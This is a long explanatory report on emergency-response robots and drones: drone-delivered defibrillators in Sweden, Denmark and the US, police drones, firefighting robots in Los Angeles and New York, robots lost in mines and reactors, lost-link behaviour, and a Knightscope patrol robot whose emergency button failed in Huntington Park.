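In most cases, the drone did not take off. Bad weather accounted for 26% of the 139 alerts without a flight, closed air traffic control for 22%, and cancellation by the dispatch centre for 19%. Another 17% were at addresses where the drone could not deliver, such as buildings of more than five storeys. The rest were due to technical faults or darkness, as the drones could not fly at night until an upgrade in October 2021. After take-off, the dispatch centre cancelled 11 flights and technical faults ended three.

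Many alerts were not for treatable cardiac arrests. Crews found 63 patients already dead and another 63 with a beating heart and some other condition. Sending a drone on weak evidence is still sensible, because an unnecessary flight does far less harm than a missed arrest.

The researchers had arrival times for both drone and ambulance in 55 cases. The drone arrived first in 37 (67%), with a median lead of 3 minutes 14 seconds. The median time from emergency call to defibrillator delivery was 7 minutes 11 seconds, longer than the three to five minutes within which a shock should be given. Identifying the cardiac arrest took almost two minutes and getting airborne another 80 seconds, and a faster drone would shorten only the flight that follows. Over the median distance of 1.8 kilometres, raising the speed from 60 to 90 kilometres an hour saves about 36 seconds.

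The second large loss came after the drone had delivered the AED. In 12 of the 18 treated cardiac arrests where the drone arrived first, nobody attached the AED in time. Call recordings showed that dispatchers seldom mentioned it.

### Why a delivered defibrillator may stay on the ground

When a dispatcher tells a lone caller to fetch an AED delivered by drone, the caller has to stop compressions. Dalby-Pedersen, Bergström and colleagues (2024), in *Dispatcher nurses' experiences of handling drones equipped with automated external defibrillators*, interviewed ten nurses at the Gothenburg dispatch centre and found that they disagreed about whether this was acceptable. One thought a break of two or three minutes was reasonable, while another said that CPR should never pause. Several said they concentrated so closely on the caller that they lost track of the drone on their screen. One nurse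 had cancelled the drone a few times because an ambulance was about to arrive.

Simulations have measured how long chest compressions stop when a drone delivers a defibrillator. Smith, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response*, asked 11 volunteers in the United Kingdom to treat a manikin alone at a disused airfield, with a real call-handler on the phone. The drone delivered the AED in nine runs. Volunteers stopped compressions for a median of 2 minutes 32 seconds, of which they spent only 16 seconds fetching the AED. They spent the rest opening an unfamiliar case, attaching the pads and trying to follow both the call-handler and the AED's voice prompts, which often conflicted. In two of the nine runs, the volunteer never delivered a shock. An earlier British simulation, *The impact of drone delivery of an automated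 external defibrillator*, found an interruption of almost two minutes with the AED 11 metres away.

In the airfield runs, volunteers took roughly 2 minutes 50 seconds to deliver the first shock once they could safely approach the AED. The Swedish drones' typical lead was 3 minutes 14 seconds, so this would leave less than half a minute. For a lone bystander, fetching the AED makes little sense if the crew is a minute away and much more if it is ten minutes away, but nobody has established how far away the crew must be to justify it. A dispatcher at least needs to see the expected arrival times of the ambulance and the drone on the same screen.

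When two bystanders are present, one can fetch the AED while the other continues compressions. The Gothenburg dispatch centre therefore tells dispatchers to mention the AED whenever several people are present, and to use their judgement when there is only one.

Training dispatchers seems to increase the use of drone-delivered AEDs. From June 2022 the centre gave its dispatchers a 20-minute online course, a practice AED and a card with the words to say. A coordinator reminded them during calls, using a tablet that showed the drone's position and a photograph of where the AED had landed. Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators*, reviewed 123 deliveries that arrived before the ambulance between 2020 and 2023, some of them from the earlier study. In the 62 cases where bystanders gave CPR, dispatchers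 told callers to fetch the AED in 7 of 22 cases before the training and 23 of 40 afterwards. Patients had an AED attached in 6 of the 22 earlier cases and 20 of the 40 later ones.

The comparison had no control group, and the dispatchers were also getting used to the drones, so training may not explain all of the improvement. Two patients were shocked in each period. An AED will not shock a heart that has stopped altogether, and only 9 of the 68 treated arrests in the 2023 study began with a shockable rhythm.

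### What is known about survival

Some people have survived after treatment with a drone-delivered AED, but no study has shown that the drones raise survival. The 2023 study has 30-day outcomes for 15 treated patients whose drone delivered an AED. Two of them survived, compared with four of 43 patients without a delivery. One more death in the first group would have made its survival rate lower than the second group's, and the drone did not arrive first for one of the first group's two survivors.

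The newest Swedish cases are encouraging but come from the drones' operator, Everdrone. Västra Götaland region made the service part of its regular emergency response in 2026, with six bases covering more than 300,000 people. Everdrone's *Drone-delivered AED used in life-saving cardiac arrest response in Sweden* (2026) describes a man in his sixties in Borås who received a shock from a drone-delivered AED on 19 July and regained a pulse before going to hospital. In September, a woman in Askim called for help when her husband collapsed. According to Tech.eu's *Everdrone helps save another life with drone-delivered defibrillator in Sweden* (2026), two neighbours saw the drone, recognised its ambulance colours and went to the house. One fetched the AED while the other helped with CPR. The man went home after nearly three weeks in hospital. The drone thus also attracted the extra help that dispatchers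 had often lacked, though nobody had designed it to do so. Everdrone has good reason to publicise its successes, and it is impossible to tell from these cases what would have happened without a drone.

Denmark's trial was less successful. Sjøgren (2025), in *Semi-autonomous drones can rapidly deliver a defibrillator to cardiac arrest locations*, reports that one drone in Aalborg flew to 16 of the 49 cardiac arrests reported during its operating hours. It arrived before the ambulance three times, by 6 seconds, 39 seconds and 2 minutes 25 seconds. In the last two cases, volunteers with their own defibrillator were already there. Nobody used the drone's defibrillator in any of the 16 cases. The area lay along a main road to the university hospital, and ambulances took 3 minutes 25 seconds on average, compared with 4 minutes 47 seconds for the drone.

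Location probably explains much of the gap between the two countries. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, only four of which involved real patients. One early Swedish study estimated that a drone would arrive first in 93% of rural cases, saving 19 minutes on average, but in only 32% of urban cases, saving a minute and a half. Drones can save more time in rural areas but reach fewer patients there, which makes each rescue more expensive.

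American programmes are smaller still. HealthDay's *Drones Could Soon Fly Blood, Defibrillators And Medicine To Patients* (2026) reports that drones run by Archer First Response Systems had answered 15 emergency calls in two Florida counties since May 2024. On one call, a woman put the AED's pads on her husband about four minutes before crews arrived, but his heart rhythm was one that a shock could not correct, and he died. Duke University leads a pilot study in Clemmons, North Carolina, and James City County, Virginia. The study aims to deliver an AED within five minutes for more than half the people in the area, according to HealthDay's *Could Drone-Delivered Defibrillators Save Lives?* (2026).

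A trial large enough to measure survival would need many such areas. If drones raised survival among treated arrests from 10% to 12%, a trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level). The Swedish study area produced 68 treated arrests in eleven months, so it would take about a century to fill both groups. Joseph Ornato, a professor of emergency medicine and one of the pilot's leaders, wants a randomised trial across several cities next. He expects the whole process to take at least five years, according to WVTF's *VCU and James City County study drone delivery of defibrillators* (2026).

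### Police drones as first responders

The American pilot programme relies on police forces that already had drones. WVTF reports that in Virginia, law enforcement officers fly the drones, and the operator listens in on emergency calls to judge whether the patient has a heart problem. A person therefore decides whether to launch, while in Sweden that decision is automated.

Listening in on emergency calls is standard practice in "drone as first responder" programmes, which send a police drone to the scene ahead of the patrol car. Chula Vista, a city in California, started the first such programme in the United States in 2018. An officer at police headquarters follows incoming calls and picks those where a view from above might help, such as a fight, a crash, a fire or a report of a weapon. The drone takes off from a rooftop. Officers on the way can watch its video on their phones while the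 pilot describes the scene by radio.

The pilot may be able to tell officers whether anyone is hurt, which way a suspect went, or that the emergency is over. Chula Vista's police have cited a report of a man waving a gun outside a taco shop. The pilot saw that he was holding a cigarette lighter, and the officers knew this before they met him. An early description can calm a response, but it can also inflame one if the pilot mistakes a phone for a gun, because officers will arrive expecting a gun. Pilots should report what they can see ("a dark object in his right hand") and how sure they are.

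Most evidence on performance comes from police departments' own counts. Chula Vista's department has reported that between a fifth and a quarter of its drone responses made a patrol visit unnecessary. That could free many hours for other calls, but the count can't measure how many of those visits would have taken place without the drone, or how often someone indoors still needed help. A department could find out by sending an officer to a random sample of the calls it was about to cancel.

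Comparing average response times favours drones, because they fly only in suitable weather to selected calls within range, while patrol cars go everywhere. A fair comparison uses arrival times from the same call, as Schierbeck and colleagues did. Arrival also means less for a police drone, because it can observe a stabbing but can't treat the victim.

Critics object that a drone's camera passes over hundreds of homes whose residents did not call for help. Because drones go where the calls are, they fly over some neighbourhoods far more often than others. In 2024, reporters at *Wired* analysed nearly 10,000 of Chula Vista's flights and found that poorer residents were more exposed to the drones. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose. The American Civil Liberties Union warns that departments may gradually move from answering calls to routine patrol.

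Police reply that a drone answering a call is not on patrol, that it can make an armed visit unnecessary, and that its camera can face the horizon on the way. Chula Vista also publishes records of its flights, which is partly why outsiders have been able to examine them. These replies are good where the rules are binding and someone checks the records, but they are weaker against the concern that a drone sent for one purpose will be used for another. WVTF notes that the existing drone programmes at the two defibrillator sites can also be used for surveillance. Medical flights should have their own rule against using the video for anything else, so that a family asking for a defibrillator doesn't have to wonder whether police will use the flight to search their garden.

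### Keeping drones clear of other aircraft

Defibrillator drones fly at the heights where rescue helicopters land and take off. In Sweden, the study's drones flew only in controlled airspace, and a controller had to approve each flight by voice. Approval took 20 seconds in the snow-shovelling case, but no drone could fly when the control tower was closed, however urgent the call. When Everdrone later chose sites for its Stockholm service, it analysed available airspace as well as past emergencies, according to Cuenca (2026) in the trade magazine *AirMed&Rescue*.

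Denmark explicitly gave medical and rescue helicopters priority over drones. Sjøgren reports that a drone had to stay on the ground or land if one of these helicopters entered the airspace. This is the right priority, since a collision could kill everyone aboard the helicopter, but it may delay a defibrillator that another patient needs. The dispatcher needs to know about the delay at once, so that a caller does not stop compressions to look for a drone that is not coming.

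In two runs of the British simulation, the drone reached the scene and then returned to base automatically because a poor connection kept interrupting its location reports. This lost-link behaviour was sensible for the safety of other aircraft, but Smith and colleagues found that the call-handler had no script for an aborted or delayed delivery.

In the United States, drones must give way to all other aircraft, and pilots must generally keep their drones in sight unless they have a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration usually places a temporary flight restriction over a wildfire, which closes the airspace to nearly all aircraft not working for the response. A fire or police drone can fly there with approval and in coordination with the people directing the other aircraft, who need to know its height and position.

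Such a restriction was in force over Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, when a drone hit the firefighting aircraft at the Palisades fire. Its human pilot had launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage, flown it more than 2.5 kilometres and lost sight of it before the collision. He later pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. The collision is therefore evidence about unauthorised drones and careless pilots, not about how reliably an autonomous drone would have kept away.

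Geofencing software could have kept the drone out of the closed area. Four days after the collision, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, announced that its American apps would replace most such blocks with warnings and leave the decision to the pilot. In an emergency, a hard block can also ground the fire service's own drone until someone unlocks it. It would be better to keep the block for everyone by default and give the official in charge of the airspace a quick way to lift it for a specific aircraft.

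## Fire and rescue robots under an incident commander

A firefighting robot has to use the same doors, ramps and stairs as the crews, usually while trailing a hose, whereas a drone can keep out of responders' way by staying above them.

### The Los Angeles robot

The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) has used a Thermite RS3, a tracked vehicle made by Howe & Howe Technologies, since October 2020. It has a plough blade at the front, a winch, and a large nozzle on top. According to LAFD (2020), it weighs 3,500 pounds (1.6 tonnes), reaches 13 kilometres an hour and can spray about 9,500 litres of water a minute over a distance of 90 metres. It is 1.65 metres wide, so it fits through a loading dock but not an ordinary door.

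Crews supply the water through hoses attached to seven inlets at the back of the robot, according to Petrillo in *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*. A 30-metre length of one of these hoses holds almost 100 kilograms of water, so with all seven connected, the robot must drag nearly 700 kilograms of water for every 30 metres of hose behind it.

A firefighter drives the robot with a controller strapped to the front of their body, watching video from ordinary and thermal cameras. Assistant Chief Wade White told the trade site FireRescue1 that only certified operators may drive it, to avoid hurting anyone or getting the robot destroyed. His team had to write the department's guidance on when to use the robot because it came without any (FireRescue1's *From Paris to Los Angeles*).

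The robot travels on a trailer and goes to a fire if the incident commander asks for it, or when a large fire reaches a second alarm, which is a call for more crews and engines. This rule comes from an article on the trade site TheBigRedGuide, based on the maker's account, which also reports 30 deployments in the first year and a half. Petrillo reports 39 after about three years. If both counts are right, the department used the robot much less often after the first year and a half.

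### When a commander sends it in place of a crew

Fire commanders distinguish an offensive attack, with crews inside the building, from a defensive one, with everyone outside. Richard Diede, the LAFD captain responsible for heavy equipment, told Petrillo that the robot works mostly in defensive operations.

At a fire in Van Nuys in October 2022, crews began an offensive attack on a vacant commercial building, but the commander soon switched to a defensive one because the fire had spread so far. He also set a collapse zone, an area kept clear in case a wall falls, extending 30 feet (9 metres) from the front. About 20 minutes into the incident the whole façade came down, with every firefighter outside the zone. A firefighting robot put water deeper into the building than people safely could, according to LAFD's *Over 30 Business Saved in Van Nuys* (2022). Crews also used hand lines (hoses that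 firefighters hold) and nozzles on raised ladders, and more than 85 firefighters still needed over four hours to put the fire out.

An order for crews to withdraw can be the signal for the robot to enter. On the morning of the robot's public debut, commanders had pulled everyone out of two burning textile buildings because they feared a collapse. The robot then used its blade to push its way in. LAFD's *Hours-Long Fire Suppression Effort Saves Neighboring Businesses* (2022) describes the robot entering a party-rental warehouse in Shadow Hills after hours of heat had brought down the roof.

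The commander has to account for every crew member before the robot starts spraying. At full flow the nozzle delivers 9.5 tonnes of water a minute, enough to knock down a firefighter who missed the order to leave. If none drains away, ten minutes of spraying adds 95 tonnes to a building that may already be close to collapse. The operator and the people feeding the hoses also have to stay outside the collapse zone, which limits how far in they can support the robot.

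The department has continued to use the robot in 2026, for several different jobs:

- In January, a fire was burning 47 metres inside a culvert under a wooden parking structure. The commander sent the robot in to keep crews away from the toxic smoke, according to Nicol, in *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel*. About 35 firefighters attended, and they planned to pull the debris apart with heavy equipment (CBS News' *LAFD crews in Sepulveda Basin use firefighting robot to extinguish blaze*).
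- In June, a cold-storage warehouse holding 85 million pounds of frozen food burned in Boyle Heights. Crews could not safely enter because of the collapsed roof, solar panels and tall storage racks, as Los Cerritos Community News' *LAFD Chief Hopes Boyle Heights Warehouse Fire Will Be Extinguished by Friday* (2026) reports. The department used a robot to assess the interior (Random Lengths News' *Officials Provide Update on Progress to Control Warehouse Fire* (2026)). Six days after the fire began, crews were still dismantling the building from outside to reach hot spots.
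- In November, the robot helped at a flooring business in Central Alameda, where about 200 firefighters attended. Heavy equipment removed parts of the structure to expose the flames, according to Canyon News' *Major Commercial Fire Battled By Firefighters In Central Alameda*.

Howe & Howe's robotics manager has suggested that a robot could replace 10 of 40 firefighters. This can't be confirmed from the Los Angeles fires, because nobody knows how many people each fire would have needed without the robot. The fires do support the narrower claim that the robot can put water where a commander is unwilling to send a crew.

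In November 2020 the robot also broke down in a basement loading dock in Alhambra that was too dangerous for firefighters to enter. It had sprayed thousands of gallons on the fire when its diesel engine sucked in foam and stopped. The department and the manufacturer then designed a raised air intake, like a snorkel. This helps with foam on the floor, but a diesel engine also needs oxygen, which a fire can use up. That is one reason Howe & Howe developed an electric model.

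White was willing to lose a robot but not a firefighter. Donors paid the machine's $272,000 cost. His reasoning holds as long as the robot doesn't break down somewhere people need to go.

### What New York learned from its robotics unit

The Fire Department of New York (FDNY) bought two Spot robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2022. Spot can walk a route autonomously, but the department chose to have firefighters control its robots remotely, according to Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022).

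The first emergency came in April 2023, when a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan. After a secondary collapse, the department did not want to send in firefighters or rescue dogs. Captain Michael Leo of the robotics unit told Petrillo that robots usually have difficulty with rubble, and that this mission succeeded because the robot could mostly avoid it by using ramps and open spaces. It also helped that the unit "happened to be nearby", as the chief of operations, John Esposito, put it in a WABC report on the Boston Dynamics website.

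Leo's second lesson concerns information. A commander running a fire response has no time to study several video feeds, so the FDNY robotics team has an officer who interprets them and reports what matters. According to McNabb (2026), in *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations*, the team's other members are an operator, an observer who watches for hazards, and a specialist who manages the data. When TheBigRedGuide published its article, around 2022, Howe & Howe's robots sent video only to the operator, who could easily fail to mention a hazard such as a sagging beam while busy steering.

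At a steam leak near Grand Central Station, a robot dog carried heat and environmental sensors close to the broken main and helped locate the source, which let repair crews order the right parts. WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026) reported in February that the dogs had gone to only one emergency, the garage collapse. McNabb's account of the leak dates from March, so the leak may have happened after that report, or WABC may not have counted it. Either way, the dogs have seen little emergency use in the four years since the department bought them. Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026) describes the department's work on drones and ground robots as a 14-year process, and Leo still wants better communications and wants different makers' systems to work together.

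Other departments are also starting by using robots to check a scene before people enter. San Bernardino County's *A new tool for firefighter safety* (2026) introduces a robot dog that can check for low oxygen and for toxic or explosive gas.

### Claims for more autonomous machines

Several Chinese developers made more ambitious claims in 2026. On 25 November, the Harbin Institute of Technology's Suzhou Research Institute sent a robot dog into a controlled fire that reached 1,000°C, and it walked out after ten minutes. The developers say that the robot is suitable for about 95% of fires, and that most firefighting robots in China are rated only to around 300°C, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026).

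A flexible suit about 5 millimetres thick protects the robot. In an earlier test, the suit protected the body but all four rubber feet caught fire, so the team changed the rubber. eWeek's *Chinese Robot Dog Walks Out of 1,000°C Fire Test After 10 Minutes* reports that after the November run the battery was at about 43°C and the joint motors at about 70°C. The battery temperature matters because an overheated lithium battery can explode and add to the fire.

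The flame test measured movement and heat protection. A separate exercise in a high-rise covered stair climbing, a simulated search for people, and sending back images and the fire's position. eWeek points out that the published description does not establish how reliably these functions work together at 1,000°C. A robot may come out intact even if its camera sent nothing useful for the last eight minutes. The ten minutes must also cover the way back, so a robot that takes six minutes to reach the fire doesn't have enough time to return at the same speed. Nobody survives in a room at 1,000°C, so the robot's ability to find people matters most in the cooler, smoke-filled rooms nearby.

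China's National-Local Joint Innovation Center for Humanoid Robots released the Linglong L2.0, a 1.73-metre-tall humanoid robot, in August. Gasgoo's *National‑Local Joint Innovation Center for Human Launches Fire-Fighting Humanoid Robot* (2026) repeats the developer's claims that it can find and close gas valves and electrical switches autonomously, use a fire extinguisher, search for trapped people, and withstand 1,000 degrees in a protective suit. The article gives no test results for these abilities.

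A robot should not decide by itself which valve to close or what supply to cut, even if it can close valves perfectly. Cutting the electricity, for example, may stop a lift with people inside or a pump that supplies the hoses. At the German chemical plant, the robotics team and the crisis managers agreed in advance which valve to turn and how far. An autonomous robot could still find and turn the valve once the commander has approved that particular action.

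A contest at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing tested similar skills. Each team had 30 minutes for three tasks: finding a box with a hazard label among several others and sending a photograph of it, shutting off valves and switches, and putting out a fire with an extinguisher. A judge had to approve each task before the robot could start the next. Teams could drive their robots remotely, but then earned at most half the marks.

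eWeek says that three of twelve teams finished within the time, without giving a source. Beijing Daily's *人形机器人化身“应急抢险员* (2026), which had a reporter at the contest, does not confirm this. It says that more than twenty teams took part over two days and that not many put out the fire, without giving a number. The twelve may have been a subset, such as the teams in one round. Three of twelve is 25%, while three of at least 21 would be 14% or less, so no one should quote 25% as the success rate of the whole field.

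Finishing is also weak evidence of autonomy unless one knows which teams drove their robots remotely. Some did, since competitors complained that sunlight and flames interfered with their view through virtual-reality headsets. The hardest part was holding the extinguisher. One robot knocked it over after several attempts to grip it. Shanghai's AgiBot team, which finished, had fitted a hook to its robot's wrist because the extinguisher was too heavy for most humanoid grippers. The course tested recognition, handling and walking between low boards. It did not include smoke-filled rooms, crews to avoid or a commander who could change the plan halfway through.

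### Robots lost in mines, reactors and rubble

Rescue teams have lost robots underground and in ruins for more than two decades. On 19 November 2010, an explosion trapped 29 men in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine. Rescuers could not enter because the mine might explode again. Four days later the army sent in a bomb-disposal robot, which stopped about 550 metres down the access tunnel when water short-circuited it. The army sent a second robot and restarted the first, but another explosion on 24 November ended any realistic hope of a rescue.

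New Zealand's royal commission on the disaster concluded in 2012 that the men had probably died in the first explosion or soon afterwards, so the robot's failure is unlikely to have caused any deaths. The commission was more concerned with who was in charge. Police in Wellington, far from the mine, made important decisions without the necessary mining expertise. A better robot would have given the police better pictures, but the people best able to interpret them would still not have been making the decisions.

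At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, damaged by the tsunami of March 2011, radiation kept people out and thick concrete blocked radio signals. Nagatani and colleagues described in the *Journal of Field Robotics* (2013) how they adapted Quince, a Japanese rescue robot, to pull a communication cable. Quince climbed stairs and measured radiation inside the reactor buildings. In October 2011 the cable failed on the third floor of reactor 2's building, and the robot stayed there. The developers then prepared two more robots that could also communicate with each other by radio, so that if one robot's cable broke, it could use the other's.

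The plant's operator, TEPCO, later lost robots inside the reactors. One got stuck in April 2015 after about 10 metres, and TEPCO cut its cable. Another stopped in February 2017 when debris jammed its tracks. These robots were inspecting damage long after the emergency, so nobody was waiting for rescue, but each became an obstacle for the next robot.

The American roboticist Robin Murphy has kept some of the best records of such failures. Her group brought small robots to the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, where one wireless robot lost contact in the rubble and the team never recovered it. Carlson and Murphy's *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005) combined that experience with nine other studies of ground robots in rescue and military use. On average, the robots ran only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Common causes included unstable control systems, short radio range, too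 little bandwidth for video, and designs that suited only a narrow range of conditions.

If failures arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during a mission of $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-t/m},$$

where $m$ is the average number of hours between failures. For a one-hour mission this gives 15% when $m$ is 6 and 5% when it is 20. Robots have improved since 2005. eWeek cites a company figure of 99% mission success for two Spot robots doing inspections at a factory in Singapore, but they repeat routine work in a building that is not on fire.

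Using very small robots can reduce the harm from a breakdown. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Singapore's rescue team brought ten live cockroaches fitted with tiny cameras and steering electronics. The cockroaches found no survivors, but one that stops working doesn't block anyone's way.

The other approach is to keep the robot where people don't need to go. In May 2026 a chemical tank overheated in Garden Grove, California, and the authorities evacuated more than 50,000 residents. US Navy firefighters came at the request of the local fire authority and the Environmental Protection Agency, and brought a smaller Thermite robot to help decontaminate the entry teams. The robot stayed in the contaminated hot zone from 24 to 27 May, where it took air samples, scouted and provided remote fire suppression. Its laser mapping system sent live data to the command team, according to Smith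 (2026), in *Navy Region Southwest Team Supports Civilian First Responders*.

### How a robot loses contact

Walls and steel weaken a robot's radio signal. Cities add interference, which Firehouse's *FDNY* lists among the difficulties of flying drones in New York. The building can also change during the mission. Researchers at USC Viterbi gave the example of a ceiling that collapses and cuts off robots mapping a fire.

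Lost-link behaviour usually starts with a timer. The controller sends the robot a short message, often called a heartbeat, several times a second. If no message arrives within a set time, the robot treats the link as lost and switches to its programmed response. A short limit causes needless stops whenever the signal flickers, but a long one lets the robot carry on with its last command after the link is lost. At 13 kilometres an hour the Los Angeles robot covers 3.6 metres in a second, so with a two-second limit it could travel about 7 metres with nobody in control before it starts to brake.

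Losing video can be just as dangerous, and a heartbeat signal doesn't detect it. Rosenbauer's firefighting robots have a control range of 700 feet but a video range of only 350, according to Petrillo. Between those distances, the operator can steer but can't see through the robot's cameras. It would be safer for the robot to treat the loss of video as a partial loss of contact and accept only commands to stop or back up slowly.

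A fire robot's response to losing contact has to cover its water as well as its movement. A nozzle that keeps spraying might hit a crew entering from another side, but shutting off the water may destroy the robot. Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first* describes a South Korean model from Hyundai that cools itself with a curtain of water, which lets it work at around 800°C. A robot with two separate valves could close the main nozzle and keep the cooling spray on. The crew at the fire engine can also shut off the hose by hand, even if every radio has failed.

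If contact returns after a few seconds, the robot should wait for a new command. Resuming an old one may send it into firefighters who approached because it had stopped.

Extra radio relays make a lost link less likely, but each relay is another machine that may break down in a doorway. DEEP Robotics (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, claims that its robots can form their own network inside buildings and tunnels when the mobile signal drops out. A cable avoids radio problems but can snag, as Quince's did. If a robot already pulls a hose, running a cable along it might add little risk.

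### Stopping, retreating or continuing on a stairwell

Suppose a robot loses contact halfway up a flight of stairs in a burning building. One crew is searching above it, and another is about to follow with a hose.

If the robot stops, everyone at least knows where it is, but it may block the stairs. Many American building codes require stairs in larger buildings to be at least 44 inches (1.12 metres) wide. On stairs of that width, the smaller Thermite, the RS1, is 97 centimetres wide and would leave a gap of 15 centimetres. A Rosenbauer robot would leave 32 centimetres, and a Spot would leave about 60, which might be enough for a firefighter with an air tank to squeeze through. A robot dog like Spot must also lock its legs or lie down before it loses power, or it may fall on the people below.

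A robot that has lost radio contact can often regain it by retreating the way it came, along a route that was passable a few minutes earlier. But the crew with the hose may now be on that route. Firefighters in thick smoke also follow hoses to find their way out, and a robot that reverses over its own hose can drag or tangle it. Some machines also retreat slowly. TheBigRedGuide reports that Howe & Howe's diesel robots must wait 30 seconds on each landing for oil to settle back into the pan. If the same applies on the way down, eight landings would add four minutes of waiting.

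Continuing could be best if the next landing is three steps away and has room to park. The robot then clears the stairs quickly and may complete its search. But it also moves further from its operator, possibly towards the crew above, and can't receive an order to turn back.

A simple comparison shows why the right choice changes. Let $q$ be the chance that a crew needs the stairs while the robot blocks them, and $B$ the harm from the delay. Let $h$ be the chance that the robot hits someone if it retreats, and $H$ the harm if it does. Stopping is better when

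$$qB < hH.$$

Suppose $B$ is 10, $H$ is 100 and $q$ is 80%, all invented values. If the stairs below are almost certainly empty and $h$ is 1%, stopping has an expected harm of 8 and retreating has an expected harm of 1. If a crew has started up the stairs and $h$ is 20%, the expected harm is still 8 for stopping but rises to 20 for retreating. The better choice depends on where the firefighters are, and the robot has just lost contact with the people most likely to know.

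Other places change the answer again:

| Place | Stop | Retreat | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open yard | Crews can walk round it | May reverse over hoses or people | May enter a collapse zone or a crew's path |
| Room at 1,000°C | Heat destroys the robot within minutes | Can save the robot if the route is open | Uses up the time needed to get out |
| Chemical hot zone | Contamination stays where crews expect it | May carry chemicals into the clean area | May reach a place where a spark could ignite gas |
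| Mine tunnel with no rescuers inside | May block the next robot | May restore contact | May bring back recorded images, or get lost further in |

If a robot loses its link to the operator in a shared stairwell, a reasonable programme would have it wait a few seconds in case the link returns. It would then move slowly, with lights flashing and a warning sound, to the nearest parking place the operator marked on the way up, and stay there. On the way, it would stop whenever it detected a person in its path. This requires the robot to recognise firefighters in smoke, so it needs testing in smoke with people in full gear. A robot that can't do this reliably should stop as soon as it loses the link, and the commander should keep it off any stairs that crews depend on.

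The commander can prevent some of these conflicts before the robot enters. In a tall building, crews often reserve one stairwell for attacking the fire and another for evacuation, and a robot can block either. If there is a third, the robot should use that one. For each mission, the operator should choose what the robot will do if it loses contact, and tell the commander. If contact is lost, the operator should immediately inform the commander and give the robot's last known position, so that crews inside can avoid any stairs it may be blocking.

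Firefighters may still have to move a robot by hand. Two of them can probably drag a 45-kilogram robot dog onto a landing if it has handles and its joints go slack when they pull a release. They can't drag a Rosenbauer robot, which weighs about 500 kilograms, so the crew needs a way past it or another way out before the robot starts climbing the stairs.

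## Police robots: an unanswered call for help and a lethal use of force

Firefighters learn what their own robot can do, but police robots also encounter people who know nothing about them, such as a frightened bystander or an armed suspect. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) divides police uses of robots into four functions: first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing, which aims to prevent crime. Problems can arise when someone uses a robot for a function it was not set up for. In Huntington Park, California, a woman tried to get emergency help from a robot deployed to deter crime, and in Dallas, police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a man.

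### The button in Huntington Park

In June 2019 the Huntington Park police began using a K5, a patrol robot leased from Knightscope, in a public park. The egg-shaped robot is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs almost 180 kilograms. It had an emergency alert button and "POLICE" written on its body.

NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that when a fight broke out in the car park, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pushed the button. The robot told her to "step out of the way". She kept pushing while it rang, then crouched in front of the camera in case it needed to see her face. Nothing happened, so Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, phoned 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head left in an ambulance. Meanwhile, the robot had continued along its programmed route, humming a tune and sometimes stopping to ask visitors to keep the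 park clean.

The alert went to Knightscope rather than the police. Cosme Lozano, the police chief, told NBC News that his department had not yet connected the button to its dispatch centre. The live video was also available only to Knightscope, so the police could not see the fight. NBC News does not report whether anyone at the company saw the alert.

Better recognition software would not have prevented this missed emergency, because Guebara had already recognised the emergency herself. "Step out of the way" was probably a stock phrase for anyone blocking the robot's path, but it must have sounded like an answer to her. Nobody knows how much time she lost at the robot or whether the delay made the injury worse.

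### What a robot in a public place needs

A robot with an emergency button needs a working connection to a dispatcher who can send help to the robot's location. If company staff answer first, they need a direct line to the local dispatch centre, because a 911 call from another city normally reaches that city's dispatchers. Someone should regularly test the whole connection by pressing the button and talking to a dispatcher, including from the part of the park with the worst signal. If the test fails, staff should cover the button until it works.

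An unreliable button can be worse than none. Let $r$ be the probability that the button reaches a dispatcher, $s$ the time it saves over using a phone when it works, and $d$ the time the caller loses when it doesn't. The button saves time on average only if

$$rs > (1-r)d, \quad\text{or}\quad r > \frac{d}{s+d}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working button saves 20 seconds and a dead one costs two minutes before the caller gives up. The button then has to work at least 86% of the time to be worth having. If the robot instead announces after ten seconds that nobody has answered and tells the caller to phone 911, the figure falls to 33%. (Someone without a phone has more to gain from the button.)

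The robot therefore has to tell the caller whether a person has answered. It should not say that help is coming until a dispatcher has sent it, whereas the robot dog at the triage rehearsal promised a medic without any information about when one would come. Ross Knepper, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told NBC News that people's expectations change dramatically as soon as a robot speaks. A robot that can ask visitors to pick up their litter seems able to understand a call for help.

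A button on a machine marked "POLICE" also suggests that the robot can call for help, and one visitor asked NBC News whether she should still call 911. Lozano had put up no signs because he did not want to advertise features that didn't work yet, but a sign saying "This robot cannot call for help" would have answered her question.

Knightscope had a commercial reason to leave the public unsure of what its robot could do. Its executive vice president, Stacey Stephens, confirmed that this uncertainty was part of how the robot deterred crime, since a thief who overestimates its abilities may go elsewhere. But a victim who makes the same mistake may wait for help that isn't coming. Deterrence doesn't justify confusing victims, because the company could explain what the button does without giving details of the cameras.

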